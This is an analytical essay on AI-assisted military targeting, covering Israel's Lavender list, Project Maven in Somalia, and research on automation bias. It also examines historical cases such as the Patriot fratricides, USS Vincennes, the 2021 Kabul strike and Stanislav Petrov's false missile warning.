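Lavender is an Israeli database that uses AI to link Palestinian men to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers described it to the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared their testimony with The Guardian. At one point Lavender listed as many as 37,000 men. The officers said the military approved its broad use after a sample check found it 90 per cent accurate.

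If that figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the men did not belong to either group. Accuracy may also vary widely within the list. In an invented example, the 20,000 men with the highest scores are each 97 per cent likely to be militants. Officers who want more targets lower the required score and add another 17,000 men, who are each only 82 per cent likely to be militants. The full list is still 90 per cent accurate, but each added man is six times as likely to be there by mistake as one of the first 20,000.

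According to the testimony, the treatment of people on such lists changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In earlier wars, staff discussed whether someone was a legitimate target, and a legal adviser signed off. After the attack, there was pressure for more targets. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each and added nothing except a "stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

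The military also changed how it treated men on the list. An official who had worked on targeting in previous Gaza operations told The Guardian that the military had not previously bombed the homes of junior Hamas members, but that it now bombed members' homes regardless of rank. A junior militant's score could therefore put his family's home at risk during the war, when the same score would not have done so before. The officers said the number of civilian deaths commanders would permit depended on the target's rank. Two said attacks on junior militants typically used unguided bombs, which could destroy a whole house, because guided ones were expensive and in short supply.

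Most of the harm from such a policy would have occurred even with better identification. Suppose the military bombs 100 listed men at home, 10 of them misidentified, and each bomb also kills three relatives. The strikes kill 90 militants and 310 civilians. Perfect identification would spare the 10 men and their 30 relatives, but the other 270 civilians would still die. Waiting until each man was away from his family could save many more.

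One officer defended relying on Lavender for junior militants, arguing that they were not worth the time and staff of a full investigation, so it was reasonable to accept the software's margin of error. Under the threshold formula, however, a less valuable target requires more certainty, so if a junior militant isn't worth investigating, that is a reason not to strike him.

The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of approved targets, and said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. Both accounts could be accurate, since the officers described their practice rather than the directives. The testimony is anonymous, though it comes from six people, and the military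 has not published review records that would show how long analysts spent on each name.

### Maven and civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi's study of Somalia for Airwars, published with The Intercept in November 2026, is the clearest attempt to measure what happened after an AI targeting system arrived. The system, Maven, reached Baledogle Airbase, where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Shabibi compared alleged American strikes in the two years before its arrival with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results.

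| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

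The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker. The comparison is between about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). With numbers this small, a difference at least this large would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven. The main alternative explanation is that the United States loosened its strike rules in March 2017, about eight months before Maven arrived. The "before" period therefore covers about 16 months under the old rules and eight under the new ones, while the "after" period falls entirely under the new ones. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the rules.

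The timing is some evidence that the rules started the increase. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) places the sharp rise in American strikes after the March directive. The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About* reports 19 strikes in Somalia in 2016, the highest annual number until then. Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019) reports more than 100 between early 2017 and March 2019, but this total does not show how many came before Maven arrived.

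After Trump lifted the 2013 limits for parts of Yemen, American forces carried out 80 airstrikes there in March and April 2017, which The Intercept called unprecedented. Maven's first reported deployments came in December of that year, so looser rules, or the administration's wish for more strikes, were enough to produce this rise without it.

Maven may still have contributed in Somalia. It was meant partly to find more targets and speed up decisions, and looser rules would have let commanders act on more of what it found. The software and the rules together could have produced more strikes than either alone. To test this, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with others from the same months and districts.

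Casualty counts can also change when a different organisation collects the reports. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. Responsibility is also hard to assign. The ICRC reproduces an account of a UN analysis of 74 airstrikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, which attributed 42 of 57 civilian casualties to Kenyan forces. Moving a few incidents from one country to another could noticeably change a baseline of 25 deaths.

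Comparing different periods can reverse part of the result. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* gives Airwars figures for whole presidencies. Under Bush and Obama, 67 actions killed at least 59 civilians, about 0.9 per action. In Trump's first term, 276 actions killed at least 134, so total deaths rose but deaths per action fell to about 0.5. These figures include ground operations and cover very different stages of the war, so they do not show that Maven made strikes safer.

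Shabibi's more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, is well supported. The study does not show that Maven increased harm either. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the article reports no company figures to support this.

### Where mistakes were politically cheap

Politics may have affected where the military tried out Maven as well as how it used the results. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told the journalist Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high."

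Early Maven models were often unreliable. According to Manson, the first generation detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Bot Mutiny notes that these figures do not refer specifically to Somalia, and developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there, so it may have been a sensible technical choice for a first deployment. But if commanders also accepted weaker software because mistakes in Somalia would attract less attention, they made errors less politically damaging but no less harmful to the people killed.

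How a government counts the dead affects how much political damage a strike does. In June 2018 the Pentagon told Congress that its operations in Somalia had caused no civilian casualties the year before. Amnesty International investigated five strikes and disputed this, and Africa Command has since acknowledged some civilian harm that it had at first denied. Experts told The Intercept (2020) that relaxed targeting standards could lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. If staff may target anyone they believe belongs to al-Shabaab, and they mistake a civilian for a member, the same mistake can lead them to record that civilian's death as a combatant's.

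Africa Command attributes civilian deaths to its own strikes only if the evidence shows that they were more likely than not the cause. *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the command confirmed strikes near the town of Jamaame on 14 and 15 November 2025, but found too little evidence to connect them with reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths. A UN-led monitoring network recorded 12 deaths there between 16 and 18 November from a mixture of airstrikes and ground fighting, so the evidence is unclear.

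This standard can produce a misleading total when the command applies it to many such cases. Suppose there are 100 reported deaths, each with a 45 per cent chance of having been caused by an American strike. The best estimate is that American strikes caused 45 of them, but the official total under the command's standard would be zero. A commander who judged the strike rules by that total would conclude that they were working.

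Africa Command stopped giving reporters casualty estimates in 2025 while the new administration settled its policy, according to *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026). Without these estimates, people outside the military have a harder time telling whether the larger number of strikes has led to more mistakes.

A strike can also follow the rules and still kill civilians. In 2023 The Intercept published a Pentagon investigation into an American drone attack in Somalia in 2018. According to the Pulitzer Center's summary (2023), investigators acknowledged that the attack had killed a woman and a child but found that the forces involved had followed standard procedures. If both findings are correct, punishing the crew would not prevent similar deaths, so the government would have to change the procedures or accept the risk.

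### Allies and host governments

In a coalition, officers from different countries may have to apply different national rules to the same recommendation. Governments often place limits on what their own forces may do, called national caveats, such as a ban on striking targets inside towns. A government can also give its representative a "red card", the power to refuse a target on behalf of its forces.

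Allies can disagree about a strike even when they accept the same intelligence. Most NATO members are parties to Additional Protocol I, which requires them to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but the United States is not. In the earlier example, a flagged person had an 89 per cent chance of being a lawful target on the broad view of who belongs to an armed group, and a 59 per cent chance on the ICRC's view. If two allies both require 75 per cent, the one that takes the broad view can strike, while the one that takes the ICRC's view has to refuse.

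NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, which makes differences between allies' rules a more practical problem. Officers from several countries may see the same box on a map. If the software gives it a single label such as "valid target", they need to know whose rules the label reflects. Listing the facts separately from each country's permissions would take longer to read, but it would avoid presenting one ally's legal view as everyone's.

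A country's refusal to take part in a strike, known as a red card, protects civilians only if nobody else carries out the strike. If a Dutch officer refuses a target and the coalition gives it to another country's aircraft, the Netherlands has kept out of the strike but the people near the target are no safer. A refusal is more useful if the coalition has to record the reason and show it to the next country asked.

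The officer also needs enough information to know when to refuse. In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The explosives stored there set off a much larger blast, which killed dozens of civilians nearby. The target was a real bomb factory, so more accurate detection would not have prevented these deaths. To decide whether to refuse the strike, a Dutch officer needed to know how much explosive was inside and how many people lived within reach of the blast. A country that depends on its allies for such information may approve a strike it would have vetoed if they had told it more.

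A strike may also need the consent of the country where it takes place. Biden's rules required that consent or another basis in international law. Nigeria, for example, agreed to American strikes on two Islamic State locations in Sokoto State on 25 December 2025, according to the White House. Consent can make an operation lawful that would otherwise violate another country's sovereignty, but it doesn't make the people at the location any more likely to be fighters.

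A host government's consent can also help hide a mistake. In December 2009 an American attack hit al-Ma'jalah in southern Yemen. A Yemeni parliamentary committee found that it had killed 41 civilians and 14 al-Qaeda fighters, and that the authorities could have arrested the main suspect, who moved about openly. According to Axadle, a leaked American diplomatic cable showed that the Yemeni government had agreed to claim that its own forces fired the weapons. The agreement made the strike less politically damaging for the United States, although an arrest may have been a safer option.

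### Retaliation and the safety of troops

Commanders have military as well as moral and legal reasons to avoid civilian deaths. Relatives of the dead may join the enemy or help it, and neighbours may stop reporting bombs and ambushes. A strike that kills one fighter and several bystanders can leave the attacking force with more opponents than before.

The threshold formula can include this effect as part of the harm of striking a civilian. Suppose that striking a real fighter saves four lives, and that striking a car by mistake kills four civilians. If every life counts equally, the threshold is 50 per cent. If the mistake also provokes attacks that kill six more people, the harm rises from four deaths to ten, and the threshold rises to 71 per cent. A recommendation with a 56 per cent chance of being right would meet the first threshold but not the second.

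The size of the effect will differ from place to place, so a commander can't apply a figure from one war to another. Residents who hate an armed group may blame it for fighting from their street, while others may blame the foreign aircraft. Oladipo reports that al-Shabaab has repelled government offensives and recaptured territory in Somalia during the record air campaign. That counts against the idea that more strikes bring quick success, but it doesn't show that civilian deaths strengthened the group. The United States may have struck more often because al-Shabaab was already advancing.

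Critics of restraint argue that strict rules put soldiers and allies at risk, because a fighter who escapes during a six-hour wait for approval may plant a bomb the next day. In January 2016 al-Shabaab attacked a base in Somalia and killed as many as 141 Kenyan soldiers, according to The War Horse. That year the Obama administration allowed airstrikes to protect African as well as American troops, without requiring proof that the target was an immediate threat to an American. Forces still had to confirm the target's identity and protect bystanders.

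The objection is weaker when troops are already under attack. Trump's 2017 rules did not apply to lethal action in defence of a unit or its foreign partners, and Biden's rules preserved the right to defend people under attack or about to be attacked. Soldiers in a firefight did not have to wait for the president to approve a named target. The objection is stronger when an attack is likely but not imminent, because a strict rule may leave a dangerous person free to prepare it.

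The exception for self-defence can also become very broad. According to Good Morning America, American forces were already carrying out strikes in Somalia under this authority before the 2017 change, when supporting local troops. If advisers accompany partner forces into contested areas, almost any nearby fighter can look like a threat. A commander could then use the looser rules for a strike that headquarters had in effect planned.

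### When politics justifies a different answer

A political fact can justify a different decision about a strike if it changes the strike's value, the harm it would cause or the force's right to carry it out. If a ceasefire begins at noon, killing a minor fighter at 11.30 may achieve little and could wreck the agreement. If a host government withdraws its consent, an operation may no longer be lawful. In both cases an officer can have no doubts about the software or the intelligence and still refuse a target that was acceptable the day before.

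Public attention is a different kind of reason for caution. Suppose an AI system flags the same kind of target in two countries, with the same evidence and the same number of people nearby, but reporters can reach only one of the countries. An officer who demands more certainty there is giving weight to possible embarrassment. If that makes staff check more carefully, civilians there benefit. But the officer has no good reason to check less carefully in the other country, where a mistake would kill just as many people.

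Political pressure for speed needs similar scrutiny. A government's wish for quick results can shorten a review without making the target more urgent, as with the fixed sites in Iran.

Biden's memorandum offers one way to limit the influence of political reasons. Officials first had to establish that a target was lawful, and then decide as a matter of policy whether to attack it. Policy could therefore rule out a lawful strike but not justify an unlawful one. Refusing a strike can also cause harm. If officials spare a known bomb-maker only to avoid bad headlines before an election, people may die in an attack that officials could have prevented.

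Under Trump's rules, an agency that wants to depart from the usual standards has to justify it in its plan, which is a useful safeguard when the change would allow more harm to civilians. Reviewers can test a claim that fighters in one district are about to attack a base, or that they leave every known location within an hour. They can also ask whether a faster check would solve the problem before they accept more civilian deaths.

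## How people judge recommendations: bias, disagreement and misleading context

Officers with the same information and orders can reach different decisions. Suppose ten officers working under identical rules review the same file on a flagged truck, and six approve a strike while four refuse. This disagreement is noise, which is variation that depends on who is on duty rather than on the facts or the rules. If all ten approve because they trust the software more than its record warrants, their decisions show no noise but do show bias, a systematic error in one direction. An officer who refuses because she knows that local farmers carry pipes on trucks shows neither, since she has a relevant fact that the others lack.

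A force can measure noise without knowing the right answer, by giving several people the same case and comparing their decisions. Bias is harder to measure because researchers have to know the right answer or show that something irrelevant changed the decision.

### How many civilian deaths experts accept

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, asked people how many civilian deaths an attack could justify. They recruited 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

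Participants read about two attacks in an enemy country during a war, one on the main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base. They were told that no less harmful method would achieve the same military advantage, so they had to judge only proportionality. Those who accepted the target as legitimate could answer that the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, at almost any cost in civilian lives, or up to a number of civilian deaths they chose. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer. The table covers people who chose a number.

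| Group | Headquarters: median limit | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median limit | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50–500 | 50 | 15–100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30–200 | 50 | 20–100 |
| Public | 47.5 | 10–100 | 40 | 12–100 |

About a quarter of these officers set their limit for the headquarters at 30 deaths or fewer, and about a quarter set it at 200 or more. If staff forecast 100 deaths, the attack might go ahead under one officer but not another. The medians are a better guide than the averages because a few participants gave enormous numbers, which pushed the officers' average for the headquarters above 11,000.

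Statman and his co-authors considered a group's agreement good enough if the width of the middle half of its answers, divided by the median, was 1 or less. They split the academics and officers into Americans and others, and none of the four groups met this standard for either target. The results ranged from 1.15 for non-American academics to 5.43 for American officers, both for the headquarters. Officers with combat experience gave much the same answers as those without it.

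The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* reports another national difference, with Israeli officers accepting fewer civilian deaths than American officers. The experiment used hypothetical attacks and took place years before the war in Gaza that began in 2023, so it is not evidence of how Israeli officers behaved in that war.

The experts did better in other respects. Academics and officers mostly avoided the two extreme answers, and on average they accepted more deaths for the more valuable target, while members of the public did not reliably do so. The experimenters also tested for bias by asking some participants whether an attack that would kill 30 civilians was permissible. Seeing this number influenced the limits that academics and the public gave. The order of the two attacks also affected the academics. Neither the number nor the order had a detectable effect on the officers.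 *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) concludes that experts understand proportionality in the abstract but disagree when they apply it.

Some of this spread is more than noise. In a reply published with the 2019 report, the law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer attributes part of it to different estimates of how much each attack would achieve. Real commanders would know more about the headquarters than the participants did, so they might disagree less. He also blames the vague rule and conflicting moral views about killing civilians, neither of which better intelligence would remove.

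Another respondent, the law professor Amichai Cohen, thinks the rule protects civilians mainly by making commanders gather information, plan carefully and give warnings. In his view it was never meant to produce a number, so the experiment tests the wrong thing. He points out that international courts have never convicted anyone solely because the number of civilian deaths was excessive. This is a fair account of how courts use the rule, but some attacks will still endanger civilians after commanders have taken every precaution, and someone has to decide whether to go ahead.

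Software makes this disagreement more important because each reviewer may decide many more cases. An unusually permissive officer who reviews 500 files a week has much more influence than one who reviews five. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes how decision-support systems affect people's responses to a recommendation from how they affect the scale and speed at which forces can find and attack lawful targets.

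Information missing from a file can also bias people. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch ran five experiments with 2,204 participants about a pilot who can bomb a dangerous enemy target only by also killing a bystander. Few participants supported the bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many supported it when they didn't know who the bystander was. Some of this difference is reasonable, since an unknown person might be an enemy. But given the legal presumption of civilian status, a missing identity should not make an attack much easier to approve. A reviewer may react differently to "one unidentified person" and "one civilian", even if the evidence about that person is the same.

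### Following and rejecting a machine's advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, takes two forms. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, which may have happened at Centcom before the Minab strike. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

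*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied automation bias and aversion to AI advice among 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples included only city dwellers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, so the study is weak evidence about experts.

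Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers, later did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 people from the original 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds for each and parts of the image obscured. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing, and decided at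 random whether the advice was right. In the control rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed their answer after human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed their answer after advice from a well-tested source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
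| Changed their answer after advice from a source still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. In both groups, the difference between AI and human advice was not statistically significant, so participants did not clearly defer to AI just because it was a machine. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was well tested, but testing made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues also report overall rates of changing answers, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, that are about twice as high as those in the table, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute levels.

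The difference between the cadets and the public remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it, so the cadets' greater skill at the task does not seem to explain all of it. Skill could matter because the public scored only 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance with two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. In rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that a cadet had an 8.3 per cent chance of following it and a member of the public 18.2 per cent.

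The figures on rejecting correct advice are less convincing. If about half the advice was correct, a rejection rate of 44 or 45 per cent of all rounds means that participants were counted as rejecting correct advice almost every time they received it. The count therefore seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it, which is not aversion. Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer, but they conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The experiment gives good evidence that the cadets were harder to mislead, but little evidence of how often either group rejected help it needed.

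It also does not prove that military training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, more of them were men, more studied science or engineering, and they took the survey three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Researchers built a detailed replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The study reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage. Adding features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

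These participants had far more relevant experience than the general public, and their screen resembled the real one. The result is hard to reconcile with the Israeli officers' testimony about rushed checks of the men on Lavender's list. Both may be accurate, because the officers were describing a war in which their superiors wanted more targets, and people under that pressure may follow advice they would reject in an experiment. Rejecting a recommendation is not always a mistake. If a strike would kill many civilians, a reviewer may need more certainty than the system can offer, and would be right to refuse the same proposal even if it came from a human analyst.

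### What a survey cannot show about combat

A participant who misidentifies an aircraft in a survey puts no one's life at risk. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course for taking part, and the median time to finish was 12 minutes. An officer at a targeting desk may be ten hours into a shift, with a commander asking for an answer and friends in the unit under fire. A short survey cannot establish whether fear would make that officer check more carefully or accept whatever the screen shows.

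The advice was also unusually bad, and a system that is wrong half the time would not stay in service for long. Users of a system that is right 98 per cent of the time would learn to stop checking it. Earlier research that Kahn and her co-authors cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If 980 of 1,000 recommendations are correct, a reviewer who has seen several hundred good ones may see little point in looking closely, and could miss some of the 20 that are wrong. The survey's ten rounds were too few to produce this kind of complacency, and it did not test errors of omission.

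Identifying an aircraft is also easier than identifying a person. Each aircraft had a right answer, which participants in the easier rounds could find by comparing the picture with a guide, but no guide shows whether a man with a rifle is a herder.

Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre tried to get closer to real conditions by simulating decisions about lethal force and recording what participants did. They caution that people may ignore a system's data entirely, although most researchers assume that people will at least consider it. A simulation can reproduce the screen and the time pressure, but participants still know that it is a simulation. Accidents are the main evidence for the effects of real danger, but each happened only once, and investigators already knew the outcome when they explained it.

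### Patriot and Aegis

How much people rely on a machine also depends on the organisation they work for. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, with the US Navy's Aegis, a combat system that links a warship's radar, computers and weapons. Both can carry out much of an engagement automatically. The paper concludes that organisations can use the same technology very differently, depending on their doctrine, training and certification, and that any of these can build in automation bias.

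Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist.

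The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several causes. The software's criteria for recognising radar-homing missiles were too broad, the battery had no link to the wider network that could have shown the crew what was flying nearby, and the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The inquiry also reported that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

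The training made sense for the war the Army had prepared for. In a heavy missile attack, crews would have only seconds for each target, and hesitation could kill the troops they were protecting. But the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later pointed out that in 2003 Iraq fired only a handful of missiles at areas Patriot defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, alongside correct warnings for the nine or so real missiles that Patriot engaged. Almost a third of its warnings would have been false, despite an error rate of 0.01 per cent.

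Before an operation, the captain and crew of a Navy ship with Aegis decide how the system should treat a contact, given its speed, height and origin, and which steps need a person's approval. They rehearse these settings and normally leave the decision to fire with a person, keeping fully automatic engagement for emergencies such as a wave of fast missiles. Patriot crews, by contrast, mostly supervised a process that ran automatically unless they stopped it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the 2003 Patriot accidents for the Army, criticised training that drilled crews in fixed routines and gave them little practice in judging when the system might be wrong.

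The 2003 Patriot accidents do not establish that the Navy's approach is safer. An Aegis warship carries a larger and more specialised crew than a Patriot battery, the two systems often face different threats, and nobody has published error rates for both in equally ambiguous situations. The deadliest mistake involving either system happened on an Aegis ship. CSET warns that accidents remain possible even when an organisation works to reduce automation bias, especially when people are under stress.

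### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The Airbus was on a routine flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran used for both civilian and military flights. The cruiser launched its missiles only about seven minutes after the plane took off.

The crew of USS Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats, and American intelligence had reported that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors after the Stark's captain failed to defend the ship in time. When an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the Vincennes, some of the crew thought it might be joining the battle.

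One sailor checked the civilian flight timetable and missed Flight 655, which had left late. He also reported a military identification code that an F-14 might transmit. The airliner was transmitting a civilian code, and investigators thought his equipment might have picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Other crew members then called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, although the ship's own recordings showed it climbing steadily along a commercial air route.

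The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, called this "scenario fulfillment". In its view, a key crew member had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. Later analysts have also suggested that the system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a different aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read an accurate altitude for the wrong aircraft. If that happened, the display's design contributed to the error, and expectation made the error easier to believe.

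Kahn and colleagues cite the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The inquiry supports a narrower description. Aegis recorded the correct height, course and transponder code, but the crew had to work out the type of aircraft from these. They misread or misreported the data rather than knowingly overruling a correct label, so greater trust in the system would not have helped unless they had also read its data correctly.

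The frigate USS Sides was nearby, tracking the same aircraft as Vincennes, and its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat. Vincennes was in a gun battle and Sides was not. This suggests that the stress of the fight affected how the crew of Vincennes read their screens, but does not prove it, since the two crews also differed in other ways.

The facts about the F-14s and the gunboats justified watching the aircraft closely, and they meant that waiting would be more dangerous if it was hostile. But other context should have counted against the aircraft being hostile. Airliners used that route every day, and a civilian flight was due. An attacking fighter would also have had little reason to climb steadily through a commercial air corridor.

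### The Kabul drone strike

The crew of the Vincennes had only minutes to decide, whereas the American forces who carried out the mistaken strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had watched one man for about eight hours. No published account attributes the Kabul mistake to an AI system.

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from the Islamic State group had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack, possibly using a white Toyota Corolla. That morning, surveillance staff began following a white Corolla after it stopped at a building they associated with the group. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation.

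Ahmadi spent the day driving colleagues around and loading containers of water for his family into the car. The people watching thought the containers held explosives. When he reached home, a drone fired a missile at the car, killing him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

White Corollas are very common in Kabul. If a bomber and 10,000 other people drive one, the description narrows the search to 10,001 cars. Staff found the match persuasive because they combined it with the stop at the suspected building and then interpreted everything else in light of both. Stops around the city and heavy containers are normal in an aid worker's day. They seemed to confirm the plot only because the watchers already believed in it, so eight hours of video added much less evidence than it appeared to.

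Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike. He found no violation of the law of war, but he did find communication failures and confirmation bias, the tendency to see new information as support for what one already believes. Video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the missile launch, though he thought someone could easily have missed the child in real time. The military at first treated a second explosion after the missile hit as evidence that the car had contained a bomb, but officials later thought a gas tank was a more likely cause.

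Another bomb at the airport could have killed many people, so commanders had good reason to accept more doubt than usual. But the watchers could have used some of the eight hours to find out who worked at the building and whether anyone there had an ordinary reason to carry containers. The answers could have saved the family without putting the airport in any more danger.

Software might not have interrupted this reasoning. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of software that looks for threats in the way people walk and mistakes a civilian with a disability for a threat. A user who already thinks the person looks suspicious will probably not notice the false alarm. If a system had flagged Ahmadi's car, it might have seemed to provide a second opinion, even though it was responding to the same signs as the people.

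### Stanislav Petrov and the false missile warning

Context can also help people correct a machine. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the early-warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine, and he told them it was a false alarm.

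Petrov later said he had expected a real American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, not five. The warning system was also new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar could not yet have confirmed a launch, so he had to wait several minutes to find out whether he was right. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the satellites' false alarm.

The political situation might have persuaded another officer to believe the warning. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Soviet relations with the United States were very bad. Petrov knew this, but he also considered whether the warning matched the attack he feared. A planned American first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, while a malfunction could easily produce five false launches, so the small number was evidence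 against an attack.

Petrov's reasoning could have been wrong. An enemy might have launched a few missiles to destroy the Soviet leadership before the main attack, and he said afterwards that he had never been certain. Much of what people know about his thinking comes from interviews he gave years later, when he knew the alarm had been false. If there had been an attack, the same decision would have given Soviet leaders several minutes less warning, and historians would probably describe him as the officer who ignored the satellites. But if his superiors had believed a false alarm, they could have started a nuclear war, while radar would soon have detected real missiles. He therefore had a strong reason not to report an attack, even though he had considerable doubt either way.

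Petrov's case is weaker evidence for keeping people in control of weapons than its frequent use suggests. People remember him for being right, and the crew of Vincennes were also people in control. The cases are more useful for comparing how people treated what they knew. Petrov had a specific idea of what a real attack would look like, and the warning didn't match it, whereas people on Vincennes and in Kabul found ways to fit almost anything they saw into the attack they expected.

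### Context that counts in only one direction

A calculation shows how more information can make a judgement worse. In the first district of the earlier example, a flagged person had a 15 per cent chance of being a fighter. Suppose a reviewer makes nine independent checks on this person, such as where he travels and who visits his house. Each check gives a suspicious result for two-thirds of fighters and one-third of civilians, so a suspicious result doubles the odds that he is a fighter and an innocent result halves them.

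A typical civilian produces three suspicious results and six innocent ones. A reviewer who counts all nine multiplies the odds by 8 and divides them by 64, which lowers the probability from 15 per cent to about 2 per cent. A reviewer who counts the three suspicious results but explains away the six innocent ones raises it to 59 per cent. With 18 checks and the same proportions, the first reviewer's estimate falls to about 0.3 per cent and the second's rises to 92 per cent, so the extra checks make the biased reviewer more confident that a civilian is a valid target.

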